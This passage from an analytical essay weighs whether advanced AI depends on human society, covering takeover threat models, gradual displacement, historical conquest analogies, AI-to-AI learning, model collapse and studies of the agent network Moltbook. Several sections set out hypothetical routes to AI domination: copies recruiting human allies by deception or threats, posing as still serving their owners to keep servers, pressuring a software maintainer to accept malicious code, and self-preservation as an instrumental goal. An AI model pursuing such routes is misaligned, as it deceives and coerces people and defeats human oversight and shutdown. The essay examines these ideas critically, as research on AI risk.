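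Sotala and Yampolskiy note that even an AGI that was expensive to develop could spread quickly, because copying it would be cheap. They also give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", to which rapid automated trading contributed. Such systems can do harm before a human supervisor can react. Faster copies would leave people less time to notice a problem and agree on what to do about it.

These copies would have ordinary social skill, since they could do any remote job, including sales and negotiation. Their collective organisation would set them apart. Arendt's claim that power needs numbers is therefore less reassuring here than it first seems, because the copies would provide the numbers themselves. Like her slaveholders, they could rely on solidarity with one another and use force on everyone else.

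However, Karnofsky assumes this solidarity. He asks only whether AIs that worked together against humanity, for whatever reason, would win. Copies of one model would at least share habits and conventions. Systems from rival companies might not, and two DORA agents from separate training runs did badly when put together.

The copies would also run on servers that people can switch off, so Karnofsky thinks they would need some property of their own, safe from shutdown. He suggests they might get it by recruiting human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, or they might pretend to be still working for the company that owned the servers. Both approaches would rely on human trust, and the first would also require people to rent buildings and sign contracts. Nintil adds that AGI-level systems will probably be too large to run outside big data centres, so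 good security at a few cloud companies could do a lot to contain them. Some of the essay's reviewers thought it would be easier to spread a model across many smaller machines than Nintil suggests.

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if people had already put AI systems in charge of companies, robots and weapons. Karnofsky expects this to happen by default, because it would be profitable.

### Displacement without a fight

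Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a slow route to AI power through ordinary business decisions. Employers automate a task when a machine can do it more cheaply, faster, for longer or with fewer mistakes. The remaining tasks require adaptability, and as they become a larger share of the economy, the incentive to build adaptable machines grows. Armed forces have similar reasons to automate. In 2000, the US Congress told the military to make a third of its deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

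Governments might find it hard to hold back from replacing workers with AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that capable AI agents effectively turn capital into labour, so a country's economic power will come to depend on how good its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A country that kept people in jobs that machines did better could fall behind its rivals.

The AI systems in this scenario would hardly need to persuade anyone. Buyers would have their own reasons to want them, as they do with tractors. The systems would need human permission at every step, and people would keep giving it. People would also have to trust the systems to work reliably, but that kind of trust doesn't depend on charm. Human manual labour would remain important in some industries for years, but less so as robots improved.

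At first, this would be displacement rather than domination. Suppose a farming region transfers control of its irrigation from a committee of farmers to an automated system that wastes less water. Thirty years later, the number of farms has doubled, nobody alive has operated the sluices by hand, and the system has started to favour some districts for reasons nobody understands. The farmers could still vote to switch it off, but most of their crops would die. They have lost control of their water, although the system never deceived or threatened anyone.

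Arendt saw something similar in bureaucracy, which she called "rule by Nobody". She considered it the most tyrannical form of rule because no one is left to answer for what it does. The term might also fit an economy that people could no longer steer.

A defender of premise 1 can point out that displacement is the slowest of these routes, which gives people the most time to object. Governments could require companies to keep trained staff and manual controls, and could bar machines from making certain decisions. Whether they would do so in time depends on human politics. An AI with social skill might lobby against such laws, but an AI without it would benefit just as much if nobody passed them.

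### What happened in Mexico and Peru

A few times in history, a small force has taken over a much larger society. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* uses three of these cases to argue that an AI might not need overwhelming superiority. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later, the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people, had fallen. Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor in an ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand soldiers when he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

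Kokotajlo doubts that technology fully explains Cortés's conquest of Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered it if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He credits the invaders with better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. They knew which promises they could break and how to turn one group against another.

In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. If this is a precedent for AI takeover, it is a precedent for one that depends on social skill. Kokotajlo himself suggests picturing humans against humans with AI advisers, where the advisers somehow end up in charge, rather than humans against robots.

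Historians dispute how much the Spaniards achieved. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, denies that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war among native peoples with their own political aims. The critic in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* thinks Restall sometimes attacks straw men. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, from a history textbook, reports that historians have stressed a mixture of causes, including the conquistadors' boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within the two empires.

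Kokotajlo later tested his account by writing down predictions before reading a long 19th-century history of the conquests. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he reports that disease mattered less than some critics had argued, since Cortés controlled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. He also reports that horses mattered more than guns, and that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas had no idea what had happened to the Aztecs.

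A critic in the same discussion replied that Cortés and Pizarro had toppled new and very unpopular empires with the help of local allies, and that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who were already divided into smaller groups. The critic added that the Spaniards controlled only part of the population for a long time afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that the important question is when the conquered people lost their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences came much later. That is close to the definition of domination used here, which depends on whether people can still reverse what has happened.

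The more local allies contributed to the conquests, the more the conquests support the view that a small force needs social skill. They are much weaker evidence about a force that doesn't need allies. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* makes this distinction, suggesting that AIs that depended on human cooperation might use terror to get it, as Cortés did, while AIs that could easily overpower people wouldn't need to.

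### Breaking into computers and putting pressure on people

Nintil lists several past cyberattacks that give some idea of how much intruders can do without human cooperation. In 2021, a flaw called Log4Shell left many systems open to anyone who sent them a simple web request. The spyware Pegasus took over phones that year through a flaw in old code for reading images.

These cases show that hacking, one of Bostrom's six capabilities, can achieve a good deal without persuading anyone. They are much weaker evidence about domination, because keeping control against people who are trying to take it back is harder than breaking in. Intruders at the credit agency Equifax went unnoticed for more than two months in 2017, but once staff notice an attack, they can disconnect machines, call the police and restore their backups.

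Some targets are hard to reach without human help. Operators often keep the most critical equipment, such as the controls of a nuclear power station, off the internet. Malware can still reach such equipment on a USB drive, as Stuxnet did when it destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, but somebody has to plug the drive in. In other cases, the obstacle is a person's judgement. Suppose an AI agent is trying to add malicious code to a software project, and a maintainer has to approve every change. Technical skill alone would be enough only if the agent could hide the flaw very well. Otherwise, it would have to deceive or pressure the maintainer.

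AI companies disagree about how seriously to take persuasion as a danger. Their safety frameworks set out which capabilities they will test for and how they will respond if a model has them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as by restricting the use of its models in political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no such threshold.

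The capabilities on OpenAI's shortened list roughly match technology research, hacking and intelligence amplification, which are among those on Bostrom's list that need the least social skill. OpenAI may still have considered persuasion dangerous, but a framework of this kind has to cover dangers that evaluators can measure and tie to a specific catastrophe, and it is easier to tell when a model has broken into a network than when it has become too persuasive.

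### Whether an AI would want to dominate

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that an AI wouldn't want to dominate people. They write that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them. People associate intelligence with dominance because humans evolved as often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals rise in the group and have offspring. In their view, AI systems have no survival instinct or urge to rule because they did not go through natural selection.

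LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and they point to other clever animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over mates.

LeCun and Zador argue that the desire to dominate comes from a history of social competition. If they are right, an AI with no such history would be safer than one that had learned to compete for status. That would partly reverse the social dependence argument, whose defenders hope that an AI's need for company will keep people safe.

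The usual reply is that an agent can have a reason to seek control without any urge to rule. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise arguments by Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom that some subgoals are useful for almost any goal. More resources usually help, and an agent that has stopped running can't finish its task. An AGI that pursued its goals efficiently would therefore tend to protect itself, copy itself and acquire resources, without regard for anyone else's safety unless that was one of its goals.

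LeCun and Zador's orangutan example illustrates the reply. Orangutans don't want to dominate anyone, but they lose their homes to people who cut down forests for timber and farmland, with no desire to dominate orangutans. Similarly, the instrumental argument better explains why an AI might displace people than why it would want to rule them. Ruling them would make sense only if the AI had some use for their obedience.

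How strongly the argument applies depends on the AI. A system that answers one question and stops has little to gain from collecting resources, while one that pursues a goal for years has more to gain. Even then, asking for permission might still be the easiest way to get what it needs. LeCun has compared future AI systems to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than their boss and mostly don't want the boss's job. But staff members share their boss's basic human needs and depend on the same laws, and a few still take over.

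An agent that wanted its code approved could have a reason to pressure a software maintainer who was blocking it, even without an inherited urge to rule. Today's models have also learned from human writing, so they may have human habits even though they didn't evolve.

LeCun and Zador also concede that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but they expect the robots to remain under human command. Human command is less reassuring than they intend. Arendt thought completely obedient robots would free a ruler from needing anyone's support, so even if no AI ever wanted power, a person who commanded enough of them could dominate everyone else with very little social skill.

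## Whether AIs could learn from one another instead of from humans

Premise 2 of the social dependence argument is that the interaction an advanced AI needs must be with humans. Self-play is a partial counterexample, since AlphaZero's only opponents were copies of itself, but chess has complete rules and a clear winner, unlike languages, trades and the customs of a laboratory. It is harder to say whether AIs could teach one another these, and go on to discover things that neither they nor people knew.

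Premise 2 fails if a community of AIs could keep improving after living people stopped contributing, and eventually surpass humans. The AIs would not have to match human teachers at everything.

### A trading community of machines

Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise an economic argument by the futurist J. Storrs Hall that it would make no sense for an AGI to put all its resources into improving itself alone. An AGI that was good at designing chips but mediocre at writing software would get better software sooner by designing chips for others and buying the software with the proceeds. If it worked alone, it would fall behind the rest of society. But once AGIs could trade with one another, Hall argues, their community could improve rapidly and leave humans behind.

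Hall's argument conflicts only with premise 2, because the improvement still comes from collective organisation. People might be useful trading partners while they still had most of the expertise, but the argument doesn't require the AGIs to keep trading with them.

Sotala and Yampolskiy make a related point against Heylighen, who expects superintelligence to come from a "global brain" of people and machines. They argue that even if individual AGIs needed a society to make progress, copies that communicated perfectly might be better understood as parts of one whole than as separate individuals. They add that AGIs might come to make up most of the global brain and then do things that the humans in it opposed.

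As with self-play, disputing whether the copies count as one mind or many does little to help the social dependence argument, since one premise fails either way. Its defenders would do better to dispute the assumption that the copies communicate perfectly. Today's AI agents mostly exchange text, and two copies of the same model can have quite different notes about the same project.

### Cultures that children and birds built among themselves

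In the late 1970s, Nicaragua began bringing deaf children together at a school in Managua. Most had grown up in hearing families and knew no sign language, only the gestures they used at home. Their teachers tried to teach them Spanish through lip-reading, with little success. The children combined their gestures among themselves into a shared system, which grew into a full language that no adult had taught them.

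Younger children who learned the system from older ones developed it further. In *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004), Senghas, Kita and Özyürek asked people to retell a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Nicaraguans who could hear showed the rolling and the descent in a single gesture, and the oldest signers often did too. Younger signers more often made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs are more useful because people can recombine them to describe other events.

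The new language may also have helped people understand one another's minds. *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) reports that the oldest signers, by then adults, did worse on a false-belief test than younger signers, who used more signs for mental states. Two years later, the older group had learned more of these signs and did better on the test. The study was very small, but it suggests that people can learn some social skills from peers.

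Zebra finches provide a more controlled case. A young male normally learns his song from an adult, and a male that grows up alone sings an abnormal song with drawn-out notes and an irregular rhythm. In *De Novo Establishment of Wild-Type Song Culture in the Zebra Finch* (2009), Fehér and colleagues used males raised alone as tutors for young birds that had never heard a normal song. The pupils copied the song imperfectly, and their changes tended to bring it closer to the wild version. These pupils then tutored the next generation, and after three or four generations the birds sang much like wild finches.

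Both groups had something to build on. The finches inherited the ability to imitate and, judging by how their songs changed, a bias towards certain sounds and rhythms. The children inherited human brains that learn language readily. They also had families, objects and events to talk about, and had seen hearing people gesture.

Machines without such an inheritance can develop codes very unlike human language. In *Anti-efficient Encoding in Emergent Communication* (2019), Chaabouni and colleagues had pairs of neural networks invent a code for messaging each other. Human languages tend to use short words for common things, but the networks gave the most common things the longest messages because nothing penalised length. When the researchers added a penalty for long messages, the networks developed a more efficient code.

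These cases show that peers can build a culture without teachers from an older one, but that the result depends on what the learners start with. Language models start with human writing, which serves some of the same purpose as the finches' biology. Developers can reuse that writing for later models without asking living people to provide it again.

### Rivals that set one another problems

A lone learner can run out of things to learn once it has mastered its surroundings. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues argue that a group of learners can avoid this. When one learner finds a better strategy, the others face a new problem, and their solutions create a new problem for the first. The researchers call this series of challenges an autocurriculum because the learners generate it themselves.

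*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Hiders earned points by staying out of sight and seekers by finding them, and neither side earned any for using objects. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps before hiding. The seekers then discovered they could ride on top of a box, which the researchers hadn't expected, and the hiders began locking the boxes too.

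The agents kept finding new strategies without new instructions, which partly answers Heylighen's argument that a closed system would soon run out of changes to make. But they did so only while their small world had tricks left to find. Rivals can also cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last without being better overall. An autocurriculum that led to superhuman science would need a much richer world than a room with boxes.

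AIs can learn by imitation as well as by competition. Ferrarotti and colleagues review experiments in which agents trained by trial and error began to learn from one another, although nobody had programmed them to imitate. In a 2021 experiment by Ndousse and colleagues, agents learned complex skills alongside other agents that they did not learn alone. They could also learn what to do in an unfamiliar environment from an expert already there. In another experiment, agents learned to request and share information.

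### Passing knowledge to the next generation

For a culture to accumulate, learners also have to start from what the previous generation knew and add to it. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), Cook, Lu and colleagues tested whether artificial agents could do this. In one task, agents had to visit a set of goals in an order they did not know at the start. In another, they looked for a short route through several points. A new agent could explore for itself and also watch an agent from the previous generation.

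Performance improved over the generations. The agents also did better than agents with the same total experience in a single lifetime, so the advantage did not come simply from more practice. It depended on agents copying enough to avoid rediscovering what earlier agents knew, while exploring enough to add to it. A single long-lived agent may also get stuck in its early habits, which a newcomer can avoid.

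The tasks were very simple, and the agents passed on routes and sequences, not theories or tools. The researchers also gave the agents scores for how well they were doing. The experiment shows that cultural accumulation can happen among machines, but not that it would take them beyond human knowledge.

An exchange of ideas can also take place within one model. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines the debate-like reasoning that Evans and colleagues describe. In one experiment, the researchers took models trained only to predict text and rewarded them solely for correct answers. The models' reasoning came to include more self-directed questions and more shifts between points of view, although the researchers had not rewarded either. Models first trained on examples of dialogue improved faster.

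### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

AI agents have also worked together on a much larger scale. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete proof in Lean, the proof-checking language, in 11 days in 2026. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's technical account, the only mathematics humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents checked one another's statements.

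Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere. It maps which statements depend on which others, so any agent can find a piece that is ready to work on. A researcher also gave occasional advice about priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.

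Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's advice, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Their proof was one-seventh as long as the original. The experimenters made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers, but otherwise left them to organise themselves. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes for one another and record finished work.

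The agents therefore needed very little human help while they worked, but people had given them a great deal beforehand. Martin lists 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (minor theorems) from the earlier project. The earlier proof also built on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics developed by a community of mathematicians. The mathematics blog Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that this earlier proof followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by three other mathematicians. The agents were checking a result that mathematicians had already proved.

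Even so, the 47 lemmas are a small example of culture passing from one group of AIs to another. The second team could rely on them because Lean had checked them. Lean also rejected faulty proofs, which kept an agent's mistakes from spreading through the team. AI agents that only talk to one another, as on the social network Moltbook, don't have this protection.

### When models learn only from other models

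Without a reliable check, learning from other AIs can make each generation worse than the last. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that, and so on. When given a prompt about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

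Rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 100 mentions herons, and each model learns from 100 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of the 100 mentions herons is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model never learns about herons and can't pass the knowledge on. More generally, something that appears in a fraction p of sentences will be missing from a sample of N sentences with probability

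(1 − p)ᴺ

With 1,000 sentences, the chance of losing the herons in a single generation falls to about 1 in 23,000. But something that appears in only one sentence in 1,000 is again missing about 37% of the time. Over many generations, the models gradually lose the unusual parts of what they started with. They also introduce mistakes, which later models learn as if they were facts.

The damage depends heavily on what happens to the original data. In the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, it was much smaller when each generation also trained on 10% of the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing old data with keeping all of it and adding the newly generated data. They analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation fits a line to data produced by earlier ones. With replacement, the error after n generations is n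 times the error of the first generation. If all the data are kept, it is at most

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

times the error of the first generation. After ten generations, the error is 10 times as large with replacement but at most 1.55 times as large with accumulation. However many generations follow, the second figure never exceeds about 1.64. Experiments with language models also found that keeping the old data prevented collapse.

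Model collapse is a good reason to keep human writing, but it only weakly supports the claim that AIs need living humans, because they could archive that writing and train on it indefinitely. They would still need new information about a changing world, but some of this could come from sensors and experiments.

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues found that removing poor examples from the generated data can also prevent the decline, even if the checker is imperfect. Something similar may have helped the finches. Their song improved through a chain of imperfect copies, apparently because each generation's changes tended in the same direction. Whether AIs get better or worse by learning from one another depends largely on whether something besides their own opinion pushes them towards better results.

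### Many copies with the same blind spots

AIs could also check one another's work, but a critic who makes the same mistakes as the original author is not much use. Suppose n judges each estimate a quantity, their errors have variance σ² (a measure of how large the errors typically are), and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

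If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and 100 judges reduce the variance to a hundredth of σ². If ρ is 0.5, no number of judges can reduce the variance below half of σ², which is what two independent judges would achieve.

Copies of one model often make the same errors, and using models from different companies reduces this overlap less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models can also give very similar answers to open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

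Lack of variety could also let mistakes spread through a community. Ferrarotti and colleagues warn that learning from peers can pass on errors and harmful strategies as quickly as useful ones. If a thousand agents share a false assumption, their agreement may look like confirmation.

Human critics can help here because they often make different mistakes. Developers could also create variety by training models on different material, rewarding them for finding flaws in one another's work, or giving them different experiences. The two DORA agents from separate training runs developed different conventions for playing Diplomacy, though nobody intended it. It is unclear how much variety such methods could produce among models that have all learned from much the same human writing.

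### Collins on joining a community

In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), the sociologist Harry Collins offers a deeper argument for premise 2. He argues that a computer can't have human-like intelligence unless it becomes part of human society, because some knowledge belongs to communities and individuals acquire it only by taking part in them. For example, a machine could learn on its own the physical skill of balancing on a bicycle, but riding in traffic also requires understanding what other road users expect, which differs from place to place and changes over time.

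Collins's early research shows how much written instructions can leave out. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published information alone. The successful ones had contact with people who already knew how to build it.

Collins's later work shows how much a person can learn through conversation. He spent years talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing such research himself. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions. Of nine experts who compared the answers, seven couldn't tell who was the physicist and two thought it was Collins.

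Language models can now discuss many technical fields fluently after learning mostly from text, which makes it harder to argue that such fluency requires years among a field's practitioners. A defender of Collins could reply that the models' fluency comes from people who did spend those years, and that it will become dated as communities change. That reply seems right for AIs that live in human society. An AI that advises a parliament or teaches in a village school may need regular contact with the people there.

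The laser example is weaker as an argument about surpassing humans in science or engineering. The laboratories needed help from somebody who had built the laser, but that doesn't show the helper had to be human. If a robot had built the first one, other robots might have learned from it, perhaps by copying its control software. A community of AIs could also develop its own unwritten customs, which human newcomers would find hard to learn.

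### Deciding what is worth investigating

Proofs and games have built-in ways to tell success from failure. Open-ended research requires someone to decide which questions are worth asking, and current AIs often do this poorly.

For example, AIs have trouble judging research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a Claude model. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the test kept only pairs of proposals where their preference was especially clear. On these 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. With so few pairs, random guessing would score about 60% or more roughly one time in 25.

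Models show a similar weakness when they propose new research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models roughly matched the broad directions of human research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

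AIs do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight difficult AI research problems and had a separate coding agent run the experiments they designed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had AIs look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced humans, who had up to eight hours. Starting from human ideas did not improve the AIs' results.

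The two groups of tests also measure success differently. *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* score AIs on agreement with human researchers, so an AI with good but unfamiliar ideas could score badly. The tests by Sherburn and by Chen, Wen and Kirchner measure whether a method improves the result, regardless of what humans think of it. Some of the apparent weakness on *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* may therefore be disagreement with humans rather than bad judgement.

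Current models probably still benefit from human judgement, but premise 2 requires AIs to keep needing it. They might learn better judgement from the results of their own research. A community of AIs could pursue many projects, see which ones succeeded, and train later members on that record. This would be much harder in fields where success takes decades to recognise, or where people disagree about what success is.

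*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews evidence that humans also have difficulty learning from poor feedback. Weather forecasters become experts because they soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts often never find out. In some fields with such poor feedback, experienced practitioners are hardly better than novices. A community of AIs might learn very slowly in those fields, but human experts might have little to teach it.

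## How AI agents behave when they interact mainly with each other

Premise 2 of the social dependence argument is that the company an advanced AI needs must be human. One way to test this is to study an AI-only society, meaning a lasting population of AI agents that interact mainly with one another. The social network Moltbook has been a very large candidate since January 2026, and several research groups have built smaller ones.

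*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four conditions for a group of AI agents to count as a society. The members must have their own objectives, follow shared rules, make their own decisions, and be numerous enough and in sustained enough contact to produce patterns that no single member explains. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that exist only to write one piece of software fail the first condition, while millions of chatbots that talk to customers but never to each other fail the last. Lee and colleagues think no existing system meets all four.

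### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like site for AI agents. Agents write posts in topical communities called submolts, and comment and vote on each other's posts. Officially, humans can only watch. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) describes how a typical agent takes part. It runs on OpenClaw, a framework for autonomous agents, which wakes it every four hours or more. The agent browses the site, posts or comments if its instructions lead it to, and goes dormant again. A file called SOUL.md describes its personality, and a file from Moltbook called SKILL.md contains suggested topics.

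The size of Moltbook's population depends on what one counts. It had about 2.6 million registered agents in February, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026). When Moltbook was claiming 1.5 million agents, the security company Wiz found that roughly 17,000 human accounts operated them, an average of 88 agents each. By the end of July, only 183,565 accounts had ever posted or commented, according to *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026). They had produced about 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments.

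### How much of the activity is human

Moltbook became famous within days for agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. The news site 404 Media then found that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Even without the flaw, owners could tell their agents what to write.

Ning Li looked for human involvement in the timing of posts. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who steps in now and then will make the intervals uneven. The measure is

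coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

The study scores how irregularly an agent posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours score 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, score 1.3. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which the study classes as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which it classes as human-influenced.

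None of six themes that made headlines began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts that posted at irregular intervals. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" matched a suggestion in Moltbook's SKILL.md file. Four spam accounts, which often commented on the same post within seconds of one another, wrote about a third of all comments in the first part of the study.

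The timing method probably misses some autonomous agents. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts on a random quarter of those occasions, its coefficient of variation will be about √(1 − ¼), or 0.87. That puts it in the ambiguous middle group even though no human prompted it. Random skipping of this kind doesn't explain typical scores above 1, but those could come from the site's 44-hour shutdown in early February as well as from human prompting.

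Ning Li uses that shutdown to check for human involvement, because agents needed new login credentials afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, which fits the idea that attentive humans were running them. But nearly half the accounts active over the first few days had regular timing. Li says these agents needed no reconfiguring, which contradicts the explanation of the first result. Humans clearly steered the agents heavily, and this probably produced the most spectacular posts, but nobody knows exactly how much of the activity they steered.

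### Whether the agents changed one another

Li, Li and Zhou asked whether agents pick up the habits of a community they join, as people usually do. They define AI socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction in an AI-only society, rather than from the agent's own drift or outside events. Their data run to 8 February and include about 290,000 posts. They converted each post into a list of numbers to measure how much posts differed in meaning.

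One test concerned votes. For each agent, the researchers took a batch of consecutive posts, ten for example, and picked out the 30% with the best scores and the 30% with the worst. They then looked at the agent's next batch. With Δ standing for the change in average distance from one batch to the next, they calculated

Δ(distance from the unpopular posts) − Δ(distance from the popular posts)

An agent that learned from votes would score above zero, because it would move towards what others had liked and away from what they had disliked. The scores centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

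Another test compared what an agent wrote before and after it commented on someone else's post. Its writing moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day. Agents didn't drift towards the site's average content either, and the most active ones changed least. That average stabilized within days, but individual posts remained as varied as before.

No agent stayed influential for long. Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking for the names of influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The researchers conclude that large numbers of agents and frequent contact are not enough to produce socialisation. They think that agents mostly follow their underlying model and initial instructions, and that the population lacks a shared memory.

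The shuffled votes make the first test fairly convincing, but the study lacks a human comparison. Someone who comments on a Reddit post about gardening may not write about gardening more often afterwards, and twelve days isn't long to become part of a community.

### Busy but mostly one-way

*Agents in the Wild*, a study of 27,269 agents over nine days, found a lot of social-looking output but very little exchange. Within three to five days, the agents had produced forms of government, economies, tribal identities and organised religion. The study calls these developments spontaneous, which is doubtful for the religion, given the irregular timing of the account that founded it. Only 4.1% of the contact was reciprocal, 88.8% of comments were shallow, and the agents that wrote most about consciousness interacted least.

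Much of what the agents discussed was more ordinary. Ning Li sorted posts by meaning into 158 groups and found that accounts with regular timing spread their posts across technical, philosophical and social subjects, while those with irregular timing were concentrated in promotion and spam. *Agents in the Wild* found that 28.7% of the content it examined touched on safety, and that friendly sentiment about humans outweighed hostile sentiment by 21 to 1.

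Ning Li's estimate of reciprocity is even lower, at 1.09%, against 20–30% in typical human social networks. A human forum is a fairer comparison, since people on forums often answer strangers once and move on. Di Ciocco and colleagues therefore compared Moltbook's first six months with the six months in 2008 after Reddit first let users create communities. Moltbook had far more cases of one user commenting on two others who never responded. Reddit had more chains of conversation and more users who answered each other. Reddit's communities also stayed closer to the subjects in their names, while Moltbook's strayed further from theirs over time.

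Reddit grew steadily over its six months, while activity on Moltbook peaked in the second week and the number of posts then kept falling. Tens of thousands of agents were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds for three months or more. Owners decide whether to keep an agent running, so this drop-off may be due more to people getting bored than to how agents behave.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) emphasises the similarities with human sites. In more than 4 million posts, the researchers found that activity and popularity were very unequal and that attention to a post faded with time, much as it does among people. But these patterns don't require relationships, because a site that shows users new and already popular posts could produce them even if no two users ever spoke more than once.

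### Why one study found more social influence

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report more social behaviour in *MoltNet*, a study of 148,000 agents over Moltbook's first month. They found that agents respond strongly to votes, converge on local norms and object when others break them. But reciprocity was still only 2.9%, and about two-thirds of posts received no comments.

Feng and colleagues compared what 9,214 agents wrote before and after their most popular post, and found that 71% moved further from their own self-descriptions. This finding and Li, Li and Zhou's on votes could both be correct, although they seem to conflict, because Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents moved towards what other agents liked. The votes may not have caused the change that Feng and colleagues found, since agents drifted from their self-descriptions over time anyway and the study had no shuffled votes for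 comparison.

They also found that the most popular agents wrote about 60% of their posts after their most successful one, compared with about 35% for agents of middling popularity. If votes had no effect and the most successful post came at a random point, the share would be about half.

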